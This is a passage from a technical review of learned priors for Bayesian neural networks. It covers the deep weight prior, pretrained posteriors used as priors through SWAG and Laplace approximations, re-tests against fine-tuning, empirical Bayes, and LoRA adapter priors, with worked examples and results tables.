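The new flow generated networks that were nearly as accurate as trained ones and no closer to the networks in its training set than a newly trained network would be. On CIFAR-10, with a training set of 50,000 networks, the generated networks reached 75.3% accuracy, against 79.6% for trained ones. This is good evidence that a model can learn a distribution over whole networks without memorising them, at least when the networks are small and the collection is very large. The flow has not yet generated networks for tasks absent from its training set, which a prior for a new target task would have to do.

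None of these three flow models has served as a prior for inference. Erdogan uses the word "prior" for the Gaussian noise at the start of the flow, and the generated networks stand in for the posterior of the task on which the source networks were trained. Erdogan also steers the flow with loss gradients from a different task. This resembles combining a prior with a likelihood, but the steering strength is a free setting and nothing ensures that the results follow the posterior. In principle, a flow could supply an explicit prior density. Computing it requires running the flow backwards from a set of weights to the noise and tracking how much the flow stretches or compresses space. An inference method would have to repeat this at every step, which may be one reason nobody in this line of work has tried it.

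*Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) uses a generative model as a prior over a model's parameters, but those parameters are not the weights of a whole neural network. It approximates the posterior by combining the prior with the evidence at each stage of generation.

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, used a learned density over all the weights of a network as a prior. The test was very small, with a network of 10 hidden units trained on five two-dimensional classification problems in a row. After each problem, they drew accurate posterior samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a form of MCMC), fitted a mixture of Gaussians to them, and used the mixture as the prior for the next problem. The same network solves all five problems perfectly when trained on them together, so a faithful prior should have preserved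 the earlier solutions, but the network forgot them. Kessler and colleagues attribute this to the fitted mixture, which left too little probability on weights needed for the next problem. Normalising flows did worse, producing inaccurate samples and numerical failures inside the sampler.

A prior over a whole network doesn't have to come from fitting a flexible density to many trained networks. One alternative is a Gaussian centred on the weights of a single pretrained network. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) instead learns the prior directly from a collection of datasets.

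## What the learned kernel prior changed in experiments

Atanov and colleagues designed the deep weight prior for tasks with few labelled images. In their main experiment, they used mean-field variational inference to train small Bayesian networks on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared priors over the convolutional kernels. The source kernels came from notMNIST for the MNIST task and from CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes) for the CIFAR-10 task.

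### Classification with few images

The training sets had 50 to 1,000 images for MNIST and 50 to 500 for CIFAR-10, so the smallest had about five images per class. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 103,968 kernel weights, or more than 2,000 per image in the smallest set.

The experiments compared the deep weight prior with a standard normal prior and a log-uniform prior. The log-uniform prior's density is proportional to $1/|w|$, so it is 100 times as dense at 0.01 as at 1 and pulls weights strongly towards zero. Ashukha (2022), one of the deep weight prior's inventors, reports in the thesis *Prior Knowledge for Deep Learning* that a network with the log-uniform prior lost all its weights when trained on random labels.

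The deep weight prior gave the best average test accuracy. Its lead was larger with smaller training sets, as the one-weight example predicts. In Atanov and colleagues' plots, accuracy runs from roughly 75% to 95% on MNIST and from about 22% to 35% on CIFAR-10. All the CIFAR-10 networks were poor classifiers; Tran and colleagues' Bayesian networks reached 74% or more on the same benchmark.

The standard normal prior was also a weak baseline. Each output in the second MNIST layer is a sum of 800 products (32 channels times 25 weights). If the inputs have a typical size of 1, independent weights with variance 1 give outputs with a typical size of about 28. The usual scaling would set the variance near 1/800, and a Gaussian prior with that variance might have performed closer to the learned prior.

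The experiments also omit a comparison with ordinary transfer learning, which copies the source weights and continues training. On MNIST a direct copy was impossible because the source layers were much wider than the target layers. A prior over single kernels has the advantage of working at any width. On CIFAR-10, however, the first three source layers were the same sizes as the three target layers, so copying would have been easy to test.

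The experiment measured only accuracy. Atanov and colleagues do not report calibration error, out-of-distribution detection or tests on corrupted images in this or their other experiments. Their results therefore do not show whether the prior improves a network's uncertainty estimates, which are the usual reason for making a network Bayesian.

### Random features and faster training

Atanov and colleagues also used the prior without Bayesian inference, as a source of kernels for ordinary networks. In one experiment they filled the convolutional layers with random kernels, froze them and trained only the fully connected layers. They drew the kernels from the deep weight prior, from the collection of source kernels, or from Xavier initialisation, a standard method that draws weights independently, with a variance based on the number of connections. They tried several widths, down to a sixteenth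 of the normal number of channels on MNIST and an eighth on CIFAR-10, and averaged ten runs for each.

In narrow networks, kernels from the prior and from the collection both did much better than Xavier kernels. A wide network can make up for bad kernels by having a lot of them. If one Xavier kernel in 20 were useful, a layer with two kernels would have about a 10% chance of containing a useful one, and a layer with 32 would have an 81% chance.

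The stored kernels did marginally better than samples from the prior, so the generative model added nothing to accuracy here. The gain came from reusing features learned on similar images, which probably also explains part of the gain in the Bayesian experiment.

The generative model saves storage, at least in the deeper layers. The decoder for 5×5 kernels has about 304,000 parameters, while the second-layer kernels of a single notMNIST network contain 3.3 million weights. In the first layer the decoder takes more storage than the weights of one source network, with about 57,000 parameters for 7×7 kernels compared to 12,544 weights.

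Atanov and colleagues then trained whole networks from the same three starting points. The prior and the stored kernels again performed alike, and both led to much faster learning than Xavier initialisation. This held for classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for a VAE that generates digits. The comparisons cover only the first 300 to 1,000 training steps, so they provide little evidence about the finished networks.

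Harder, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *From Pointwise to Powerhouse*, found no such head start in a deeper network. They trained 100 copies of ResNet20, fitted a VAE to the 3×3 kernels of each layer after dropping the smallest 5%, and used its samples to initialise new networks. Over 25 training runs per method on CIFAR-10 and PatchCamelyon, a medical image dataset, there was no noticeable difference from standard initialisation in learning speed or final accuracy. The source networks had been trained on the target dataset, which should have made transfer easier.

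The two results may be compatible. A 3×3 kernel can hold much less structure than the 5×5 and 7×7 kernels in the original experiments. Harder and colleagues also measured accuracy only once per epoch on CIFAR-10 and every 300 batches on PatchCamelyon, so they could have missed an advantage that lasted a few hundred steps.

The researchers got faster learning and higher accuracy from a hypernetwork, which generates all of another network's weights together. They attribute this to the generated layers fitting one another from the start. The deep weight prior cannot provide this fit because it draws every kernel independently.

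### Why a fitted Gaussian did worse than a standard one

In the MNIST experiment, the Gaussian that Atanov and colleagues fitted to the source kernels performed slightly worse than both the log-uniform prior and the standard normal. This suggests that a simple correlated Gaussian may not be good enough as a prior.

Correlated Gaussians have helped elsewhere. Fortuin and colleagues' hand-written version improved convolutional networks a little at $T=1$ and more at low temperatures. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) fitted Gaussians to trained kernels much as Atanov and colleagues did, but used them only to initialise networks. Their main test network was ConvMixer, in which each spatial kernel acts on a single channel. On CIFAR-10 it became somewhat more accurate than with uniformly distributed starting weights, especially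 when training lasted only 20 epochs. The benefit grew with kernel size and was substantial when they froze the kernels at their starting values.

For kernels larger than 3×3, a covariance estimated from a network with 32 kernels per layer worked better than one from a network with 256, the width of the target. Trockman and colleagues also wrote a formula for the covariance, which usually worked better than the estimated ones. So a covariance does not have to match the target network closely to be useful for initialisation, though one that works well for initialisation may not be a good prior.

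The prior that failed differed from the standard normal in its mean, scale and correlations. Fortuin and colleagues' prior kept the zero mean and the variance of 1 for each weight and changed only the correlations. The difference in mean probably did not cause the failure, since Trockman and colleagues set the mean to zero with little effect, at least for initialisation.

Scale is a better candidate. Suppose the source kernels have a standard deviation of 0.1 along a smooth pattern and 0.01 along a rough one. Moving a target kernel by 0.05 along the rough pattern lowers the log density by 12.5 under the fitted Gaussian, but by only 0.00125 under the standard normal. With 50 images and ten classes, going from uniform guessing to perfect predictions raises the log-likelihood by only $50\ln 10\approx115$, and about nine such moves would cancel that gain. The fitted Gaussian can therefore stop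 a network from learning any pattern that was rare in the source kernels.

The inference method could also matter. Under the standard normal prior, the mean-field posterior can equal the prior, which makes the divergence penalty in the objective zero. If the final layer is also zero, the network gives every class a probability of 10%. To achieve a higher objective than this, a posterior must have a divergence from the prior of less than 115 nats, or about 0.001 nats per kernel weight in the MNIST network. That limit allows almost no learning, but the networks clearly did learn.

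Training therefore probably stopped far from the best value of the objective, or gave the prior less than its full weight. Ashukha describes something similar in an earlier method with the same form of approximate posterior, where the variances start small and hardly change, so the method behaves like ordinary training with a little noise. If that happened here too, the ranking of the priors partly reflects how each one affected the optimiser's path from its starting point. That would fit Atanov and colleagues' suggestion that the fitted Gaussian led to a poor local optimum.

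This is weak evidence against correlated priors because the difference was small, it came from one dataset, and three properties of the prior changed at once. A cleaner test would keep the source correlations but use a zero mean and the same variances as the rival prior. Learned priors can beat isotropic ones when data are scarce. In *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2023), a prior learned from a source task needed roughly a tenth as many notMNIST images to reach similar accuracy.

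### Segmenting brain scans

The most substantial test by another group is *Bayesian Generative Models for Knowledge Transfer in MRI Semantic Segmentation Problems*, in which Kuzina, Egorov and Burnaev trained networks to outline brain tumours. Labelled scans are scarce because several radiologists have to label each one, and each radiologist needs about an hour per scan.

The source dataset contained 170 scans of patients with multiple sclerosis, and the target dataset, BRATS18, contained tumour scans from 275 patients. The two also differ in resolution and type of scan. The network was a three-dimensional U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks a scan and then expands it to label every point. It had 726,480 parameters, and its main convolutions used 3×3×3 kernels.

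Kuzina and colleagues trained ten source networks from different starting points, then raised the learning rate and trained each one to a new solution, which gave them 20 networks. They fitted seven VAEs to the kernels, one for each group of layers with the same input resolution. These VAEs served as the prior for target networks trained on 5 to 20 scans.

They compared this with ordinary training from random weights, with fine-tuning a network pretrained on the source scans, and with fine-tuning only its first and last blocks. The main score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. If both regions contain 100 points and share 70, it is 0.7. The scores below are averages over three splits of the data, each with 50 test scans, with standard deviations in brackets:

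| Training scans | Deep weight prior | Random start | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, middle frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 (0.05) | 0.62 (0.02) | 0.61 (0.02) | 0.58 (0.03) |
| 10 | 0.71 (0.04) | 0.66 (0.01) | 0.64 (0.01) | 0.60 (0.03) |
| 15 | 0.71 (0.02) | 0.70 (0.02) | 0.67 (0.02) | 0.63 (0.02) |
| 20 | 0.74 (0.01) | 0.70 (0.01) | 0.69 (0.01) | 0.65 (0.02) |
| 100 | 0.76 (0.01) | 0.77 (0.01) | 0.79 (0.01) | 0.77 (0.01) |

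The deep weight prior scored best with every small training set. Its lead over random initialization was clear with 10 and 20 scans but within the spread between splits with 5 and 15. With 100 scans, fine-tuning scored best and the deep weight prior scored worst, although the scores were close. The lead did not shrink steadily as the training set grew, but three splits are too few to conclude much from that.

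A smaller trial used CT scans, with 443 from patients with liver tumours as the source data. The prior beat a random start in six of eight comparisons, three on livers and three on spleens. Fine-tuning did very badly, scoring as low as 0.05 on livers with 10 training scans. Kuzina and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Fine-tuning did worse than a random start in all of the comparisons with 20 scans or fewer, on both kinds of scan, so it was a weak baseline there. Kuzina and colleagues suggest that the pretrained weights were too specific to the source disease, and that passing on only the general look of the kernels avoided this. That explanation is sensible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the kernel prior, because the Bayesian networks also used variational inference and a different training objective. The other networks trained almost entirely on a loss based on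 the Dice coefficient itself. Without a Bayesian U-Net that has a Gaussian prior, the study can't show how much of the gain came from the structure of the kernels. It also scored only the outlines and did not test whether the network was less certain where it was wrong.

### Later uses

The deep weight prior has not been widely adopted. In 2022 Ashukha wrote that it is generally hard to train on models and datasets larger than MNIST. Ashukha cited the MRI study as a success, and added that the right kind of data might be unknown. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the Bayesian classification experiments.

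The closest evidence on calibration comes from Harder and colleagues, who trained ordinary networks and used the learned distribution only to set their starting weights. They grouped their CIFAR-10 networks into ensembles of five, averaged the predictions and tested them on corrupted images. Ensembles that started from VAE kernels had the lowest calibration error, and those from the hypernetwork had the highest, probably because their members were too similar.

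## Using a pretrained network's posterior as the prior

The deep weight prior keeps the typical look of a source network's kernels but loses how they fit together. An alternative is to keep the whole source network, which requires the target network to have the same architecture. If $D_S$ is the source data and $D_T$ the target data, and the two are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

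$$p(w\mid D_S,D_T)\propto p(D_T\mid w)\,p(w\mid D_S)$$

The posterior from the source task becomes the prior for the target task. This is sequential Bayes, and it gives the same posterior as training on both datasets at once. But it assumes that one set of weights is right for both tasks.

The one-weight example shows that when the tasks differ, the source posterior can have a useful mean but far too small a variance. With the prior $N(0,1)$, nine source observations with mean 2 give the posterior $N(1.8,\,0.1)$. If the right weight for the target task is 3 and ten target observations have mean 3, using the source posterior as the prior gives an estimate of 2.4. This is worse than the 2.73 obtained from $N(0,1)$ without source data. Multiplying the variance of the source posterior by ten before using it as the prior gives 2.89, which is better than both.

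### Starting points and priors

Fine-tuning usually applies weight decay towards zero, so the source task affects where training starts but not the objective. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) object in *Pre-Train Your Loss* that good optimisation should reach the same solution from any starting point, unless several minima have the same training loss.

That exception is important for large networks. Suppose the target data determine only the sum of two weights, which must be 6, and the pretrained weights are $(3,1)$. Gradient descent without a penalty moves both weights equally and ends at $(4,2)$, so it keeps the difference learned from the source task. With a little weight decay and enough time, the weights drift to about $(3,3)$ and lose that difference. A weak isotropic prior centred on $(3,1)$ gives about $(4,2)$ however long training lasts. A starting point can therefore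 preserve a lot of source knowledge if training is short and weight decay is weak, so a well-tuned fine-tuning baseline may be hard to beat.

### A low-rank posterior from ImageNet

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet. Most of their experiments used a version pretrained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. Without its final layer, the network has over 23 million weights, so a full covariance matrix over them would have about $5\times10^{14}$ entries.

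They fitted a Gaussian with a method called SWAG. It continues training on the source task for a short while with a modified learning rate and saves the weights along the way. The average of these snapshots is the mean $\mu$. The covariance is

$$\Sigma=\tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$$

where the first part holds the variance of each weight and the second describes how the last few snapshots moved together. For example, suppose two weights have snapshots $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Each has variance 1. The low-rank part alone would force them to be equal, but averaging it with the diagonal part gives a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1.5 along the direction in which the snapshots moved and 0.5 across it. Fitting the Gaussian took about a quarter of a pass through ImageNet, and anyone can reuse the result for other target tasks.

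The prior for the target task is $N(\mu,\lambda\Sigma)$, and the new final layer gets a zero-mean isotropic prior. The factor $\lambda\ge1$ plays the same role as the factor of ten in the one-weight example, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues chose it using held-out target data. On CIFAR-10, setting $\lambda$ too small hurt performance much more than setting it too large. A very large $\lambda$ makes the prior almost flat, so the method becomes close to ordinary fine-tuning.

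There are two ways to use this prior. MAP training adds its negative log density to the loss in place of weight decay, at almost no extra cost. Full averaging draws weights with stochastic-gradient MCMC and averages the predictions, which costs about as much as an ensemble of separately fine-tuned networks. These are the test errors on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
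|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, learned prior | 43.1 | 21.6 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| MAP, learned prior | 49.3 | 26.8 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Ensemble of fine-tuned networks | 57.0 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 61.0 | 36.8 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| Averaging, zero-mean prior | 68.0 | 44.9 | 11.6 | 4.4 |

With 1,000 images, the learned prior reduced the error of a single network by ten percentage points, and averaging reduced it by another five. Samples from a single chain had an error of 25.4%, so most of the gain from averaging came from combining several chains. The learned prior also helped on CIFAR-100 and on datasets of flowers and pets. On PASCAL VOC, where the network labels every pixel of a photograph, averaging with the learned prior raised the overlap score from 73.2 to 74.2.

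Averaging with the learned prior also had the lowest NLL and the best calibration of the methods compared. However, the last row of the table is a weak baseline, because those networks apparently did not start from pretrained weights. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues chose the sampling temperature from a grid from 1 down to $10^{-8}$, so the results may not be for the ordinary posterior at $T=1$.

### How curvature holds one weight and frees another

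A Laplace approximation gets the shape of the source posterior from the curvature of the loss. If source training ended at $\theta_0$, the prior adds this penalty to the target loss:

$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top(F_0+\gamma I)(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here $F_0$ is the Fisher matrix, an estimate of the curvature of the source loss, and $\gamma$ is the precision of the isotropic prior used on the source task.

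Take two weights that both equal 1 after source training. The source loss is very sensitive to the first and ignores the second, so $F_0$ has 100 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\gamma=1$. Moving the first weight from 1 to 2 costs 50.5, and moving the second costs 0.5. Now suppose the target loss is $5(\theta_1-2)^2+5(\theta_2-2)^2$, which pulls both weights equally towards 2. The MAP estimates are

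$$\hat\theta_1=\frac{101\cdot1+10\cdot2}{111}\approx1.09,\qquad \hat\theta_2=\frac{1\cdot1+10\cdot2}{11}\approx1.91$$

An isotropic prior with the same centre and a precision of 1 would let both weights move to 1.91.

Whether to hold the first weight near its pretrained value depends on the tasks. If the weight belongs to an edge detector that both tasks need, a few noisy target images shouldn't change it much. But if the target task needs the value 2, moving the first weight as far as the second takes about a hundred times as much target data. Rescaling the prior loosens it for every weight. With $\lambda=100$, the estimates are 1.91 and 2.00, so the first weight is now about as free as the second was before, and the second is hardly constrained.

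### A Kronecker-factored posterior

Schnaus, Lee and colleagues apply this penalty to whole networks in *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*. They treat layers as independent and approximate each layer's block of $F_0$ by a Kronecker product $L\otimes R$. The entry for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ and the weight from input $i'$ to output $j'$ is $L_{jj'}R_{ii'}$. The matrix $R$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $L$ describes how the loss gradients at its outputs vary together. For a fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full block has about 69 billion entries, while the two factors have 524,288 in total.

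This prior can model dependencies between channels, which the correlated Gaussian prior and the deep weight prior cannot. The arbitrary order of channels doesn't prevent this, because the prior describes one particular network and the target network starts with its channels in the same order.

#### Adding two Kronecker products

After training on the target task, a second Laplace approximation gives the posterior precision $F_1+F_0+\gamma I$, where $F_1$ is the curvature of the target loss. Each term is a Kronecker product but the sum usually isn't, so the savings in memory and computation disappear. Schnaus and colleagues therefore look for the single Kronecker product closest to the sum.

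A small case shows how. Let $L$ and $R$ both be diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so that $L\otimes R$ has the diagonal $(4,2,2,1)$. Adding the identity gives $(5,3,3,2)$. In a Kronecker product of two-by-two diagonal matrices, the first entry times the last must equal the product of the middle two, but here the products are 10 and 9. Arranged as a square, the four numbers form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

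and the closest Kronecker product corresponds to its best rank-one approximation. The result is about $(4.96,\,3.07,\,3.07,\,1.89)$, a relative error of 2%. The same rearrangement works for any sum of Kronecker products, and a standard iterative algorithm, the power method, finds the answer without ever building the large matrix. An older shortcut adds $\sqrt\gamma$ to the diagonals of both factors, which gives $(9,6,6,4)$ in this example. On random matrices, Schnaus and colleagues measured an average relative error of 0.010 for their method and 0.102 for the shortcut.

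#### Scales from a generalisation bound

The posterior covariance for each layer is $\tau(\beta F_1+\alpha\tilde F_0)^{-1}$, where $\tilde F_0$ is the prior precision. The three scales control the temperature, the influence of the target data and the influence of the prior. A grid search over three numbers per layer would be hopeless, so Schnaus and colleagues choose them by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee about the error on new data. The McAllester bound, one of the two they use, holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

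$$\text{error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\Vert\,\text{prior})+\ln(2\sqrt N/\varepsilon)}{2N}}$$

With $N=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a divergence of 1,000 nats adds 0.22 to the training error, while 20,000 nats adds 1.00, which makes the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 1. A prior close to the final posterior therefore gives a stronger guarantee. Schnaus and colleagues approximate the bound with quantities already computed for the Laplace approximation, so tuning the scales requires no further passes through the data.

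The experiment used a small convolutional network, with MNIST as the source and notMNIST as the target. The tighter of the two bounds fell from 0.999 with a zero-mean isotropic prior to 0.990 with a grid search over the scales, 0.978 with the learned prior, 0.925 with tuned scales for each layer, and 0.885 with the weights also adjusted to reduce the bound. The learned covariance and centre contributed only 0.012 of the total 0.114 improvement. The other bound, McAllester's, never fell below 1. Random guessing among the ten letters has an error of 0.9, so even the best guarantee is barely better than chance, although any bound below 1 is an achievement for a neural network.

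#### Few-shot classification and temperature

The predictions improved more. As described earlier, the learned prior needed far fewer notMNIST images than an isotropic prior, whether that prior was centered on zero or on the pretrained weights. It also needed less cooling than either, although the best temperature was still below 1. With ImageNet as the source and CIFAR-10 as the target, the learned prior raised the highest accuracy reached, but it reduced the need for cooling only at some settings of $\gamma$.

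A larger experiment took its prior from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and tested it on eight target datasets, with up to 25 images per class. On average, the learned prior often beat the isotropic prior, ensembles and ordinary networks on accuracy and calibration. But the isotropic prior did better on images of colorectal tissue, and an ordinary network did well on images of pets. The posteriors were extremely cold, with the search covering temperatures from $10^{-10}$ down to $10^{-28}$.

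### The re-test against well-tuned fine-tuning

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, set out to try Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' prior on medical images and found that ordinary fine-tuning worked much better than reported. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, their fine-tuned networks had an average error of 19.1%, compared with 36.8% in the original paper. This was also lower than the 21.6% originally reported for full averaging with the learned prior. Harvey and colleagues point out that another group had independently reached about 20% error with the same architecture, although with a version pretrained on labelled images.

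Their best guess is that careful tuning of every method made the difference. They used the original pretrained weights and covariance but fixed two problems in the released code. The code multiplied the low-rank part of the covariance by $\lambda^2$ instead of $\lambda$, so at $\lambda=1{,}000$ that part grew a thousand times more than the diagonal part. The code also applied weight decay towards zero on top of the learned prior, in effect giving the weights two priors with different centres.

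They compared three priors by MAP training, always starting from the pretrained weights. The table gives the average over three training sets, in per cent. The scores are accuracies except for the skin lesion dataset HAM10000, where they are AUROC values for telling the diagnoses apart:

| Target data | Zero-mean isotropic | Isotropic around pretrained weights | Learned covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
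| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 56.2 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 80.9 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Flowers, 510 images | 78.9 | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| Flowers, 1,020 images | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Pets, 370 images | 54.8 | 55.5 | 57.4 |
| Aircraft, 500 images | 22.5 | 25.9 | 24.5 |
| Aircraft, 1,000 images | 40.6 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Skin lesions, 100 images | 78.1 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Skin lesions, 1,000 images | 85.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 |

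The gain from a learned prior was negligible or negative on flowers and skin lesions, 1.5 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and pets, and about 10 points on aircraft with 1,000 images. With 5,000 aircraft images, the gain almost disappeared, and the learned covariance did worse than the zero-mean prior (84.2% against 85.7%).

With one image per class, the zero-mean prior did better on flowers and pets, but those results are weak evidence because a fifth of the images were held out for tuning, which left some classes with no training image.

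The proposed explanation for why learned priors help is that they bring the minimum of the training loss closer to the minimum of the test loss. Harvey and colleagues also tested this, by measuring the distance between the weights found with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and those found with all 50,000. With the learned prior, the distance was smaller for one of the three training sets, about the same for another and larger for the third.

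### Does the centre or the covariance do the work?

The re-test separates the effect of the centre from that of the covariance. Across the 13 comparisons with more than one image per class, moving the centre from zero to the pretrained weights improved the score in 11, left it unchanged in one and worsened it very slightly in one. Replacing the isotropic covariance with the learned one improved the score in six and worsened it in seven. It improved NLL in six, worsened it in six and left it unchanged in one. The learned covariance had a tuning advantage, because Harvey and colleagues searched over its scale separately from the final layer's. For MAP training, then, moving the centre helps more reliably, and the learned covariance sometimes adds a point or two.

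The results for averaging look different. In Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' own comparison on CIFAR-100, the learned covariance consistently beat an isotropic one around the same centre. Raising the rank of the covariance's low-rank part from zero also improved accuracy, but by about one percentage point at most. Schnaus and colleagues made a similar comparison with a robot's network that learned to recognise new objects in stages. Average accuracy was 95.2% with a zero-mean prior, 96.0% with an isotropic prior around the pretrained weights and 97.3% with the learned covariance. The standard deviations were between 1 and 2.5 points, so this ordering is at most suggestive.

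Covariance might matter more for averaging than for MAP estimation because it affects how far posterior samples spread. In the two-weight example, if the target data don't constrain the first weight, a MAP estimate leaves it at 1 under either prior. When that weight is sampled from the posterior, its standard deviation is 1 under the isotropic prior with a precision of 1, and 0.1 under the curvature prior. If the network relies on that weight, the isotropic samples will often be networks that perform badly. Shrinking the isotropic variance would reduce the spread, but it would also stop the second weight from learning. Schnaus and colleagues' ablations fit this account, since the learned covariance helped most at higher temperatures and with a small $\gamma$, when isotropic samples spread furthest.

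This explanation would reconcile the two sets of results, but it needs an independent test. Harvey and colleagues did not re-run the averaging experiments, and the evidence for the covariance comes from the people who proposed it. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' code also adds 0.1 to the prior variance of every weight. This isotropic term has a significant effect at small $\lambda$, so their learned covariance was already partly isotropic.

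### Priors fitted to the target data

The methods so far learn the prior's centre and shape from source data and use the target data, at most, to choose a few scales. Fitting a prior to the target data is called empirical Bayes. It uses those data twice, as described earlier, which is fairly harmless when fitting a single scale but dangerous when fitting a flexible prior.

Choosing a scale well can be expensive. In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025), Harvey, Petrov and Hughes report that a grid search took 88.5 hours for the isotropic prior around the pretrained weights and 148.7 hours for the learned covariance. They learn the scale during variational inference instead. With an approximate posterior that has the same variance $\sigma_q^2$ for every weight, the best variance for the isotropic prior is

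$$\lambda^*=\sigma_q^2+d^2$$

where $d^2$ is the average squared distance of the weights from their pretrained values.

The standard variational objective fails badly here. With $\lambda$ at its best value, the divergence penalty for $F$ weights is $\tfrac F2\ln(1+d^2/\sigma_q^2)$. For 23 million weights, moving each weight by $d = 0.1\sigma_q$ gives a penalty of about 114,000 nats. As in the 50-image MNIST calculation, learning can gain far less than this, at most about 2,300 nats for 1,000 images. The network therefore barely learns, reaching 28.6% accuracy in the paper's CIFAR-10 example.

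The remedy is to multiply the log-likelihood by the number of weights divided by the number of training examples, as if each image had appeared about 23,000 times. Accuracy rose to 87.3%, and the procedure took under three hours with either prior. Across image and text tasks, its accuracy was comparable to or better than that of a grid search. But with the likelihood weighted so heavily, the result bears little resemblance to the ordinary posterior, and predictions from the average weights were about as accurate as predictions averaged over ten samples. In practice, the method is mainly a quick way to tune a penalty.

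At the other extreme, the prior can take any shape. The variational objective is then highest when the prior and the approximate posterior are identical and both put all their probability on weights that fit the training data as well as possible. The divergence between them is zero, so nothing discourages overfitting. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, observe that an ensemble of separately trained networks is an example. If five networks each have a prior probability of 1/5 and fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves each at 1/5, so the ensemble is an exact Bayesian average. The same holds for any other five networks with the same training loss, so the argument alone cannot explain why ensembles predict well.

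In *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) take an intermediate approach. They train a normalising flow to produce last-layer weights that explain the target labels. They use no divergence penalty and rely on the flow's invertibility to stop it from collapsing onto a single setting of the weights. For larger networks, they first train the whole network normally, then replace its last layer with the flow.

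The method did about as well as others that use similar compute, but not consistently better. On CIFAR-10, it had an accuracy of 92.9% and an ECE of 0.06, against 92.8% and 0.05 for an ordinary network. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers was 0.94, which matched a last-layer Laplace approximation and beat the 0.89 of dropout, which randomly switches off units. When the training data was Fashion-MNIST and the unfamiliar data was MNIST, its AUROC was 0.72, against 0.82 for the Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation had an ECE of about 0.7 on every dataset despite high accuracy, so it must have been drastically underconfident and was probably poorly tuned. An ensemble of five ordinary networks was more accurate and better calibrated on CIFAR-10, but took about five times as much compute to train.

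### Adapters for large models

People often freeze the pretrained weights of a large language model and train a small addition to them. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a weight matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0+UV$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns and $V$ has $r$ rows. As *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) explains, this reduces the number of trainable weights from $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ to $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and $r=8$, that is 16,384 weights instead of about a million.

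A zero-mean prior on $U$ and $V$ induces a prior on the full matrix centred on the pretrained weights. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) derives its covariance. If all entries of $U$ and $V$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, each entry of $UV$ is a sum of $r$ products and has variance $\theta=r\sigma^4$, and different entries are uncorrelated. The usual adapter prior therefore has the same mean and covariance as an isotropic prior around the pretrained weights, although the sampled updates $UV$ always have low rank. The common implementation also multiplies $UV$ by a constant divided by $r$, which changes $\theta$ but not this conclusion.

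Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate $\theta$ from the target data before any fine-tuning. For a yes-or-no task, let $e_n$ be the label of example $n$ minus the probability from the pretrained model, and let $g_n$ be the gradient of that probability with respect to the adapted weights. Under the prior, for two different examples,

$$\mathbb E[e_ne_m]\approx\theta\,\langle g_n,g_m\rangle$$

The estimate of $\theta$ is large if the pretrained model makes similar errors on examples that depend on the weights in similar ways, so that a change to the weights could fix those errors together. It is close to zero if the errors look like unrelated label noise. A least-squares fit over all pairs of examples gives the estimate in at most 40 seconds, while fine-tuning takes 30 to 40 minutes.

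The tests used RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with three sentiment datasets and one of news topics. Every method shared the same fine-tuned adapter and differed only in the prior precision used for a Laplace approximation around it. The new estimate of this precision gave a lower NLL than the fine-tuned weights alone in all 46 runs, with the same accuracy and better calibration. It also beat the precision that maximises the estimated probability of the training data in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. Choosing the precision on held-out data lowered the NLL by another 0.03 to 0.09. The new estimate had the higher AUROC for recognising news articles among the sentiment data in 30 of 34 runs.

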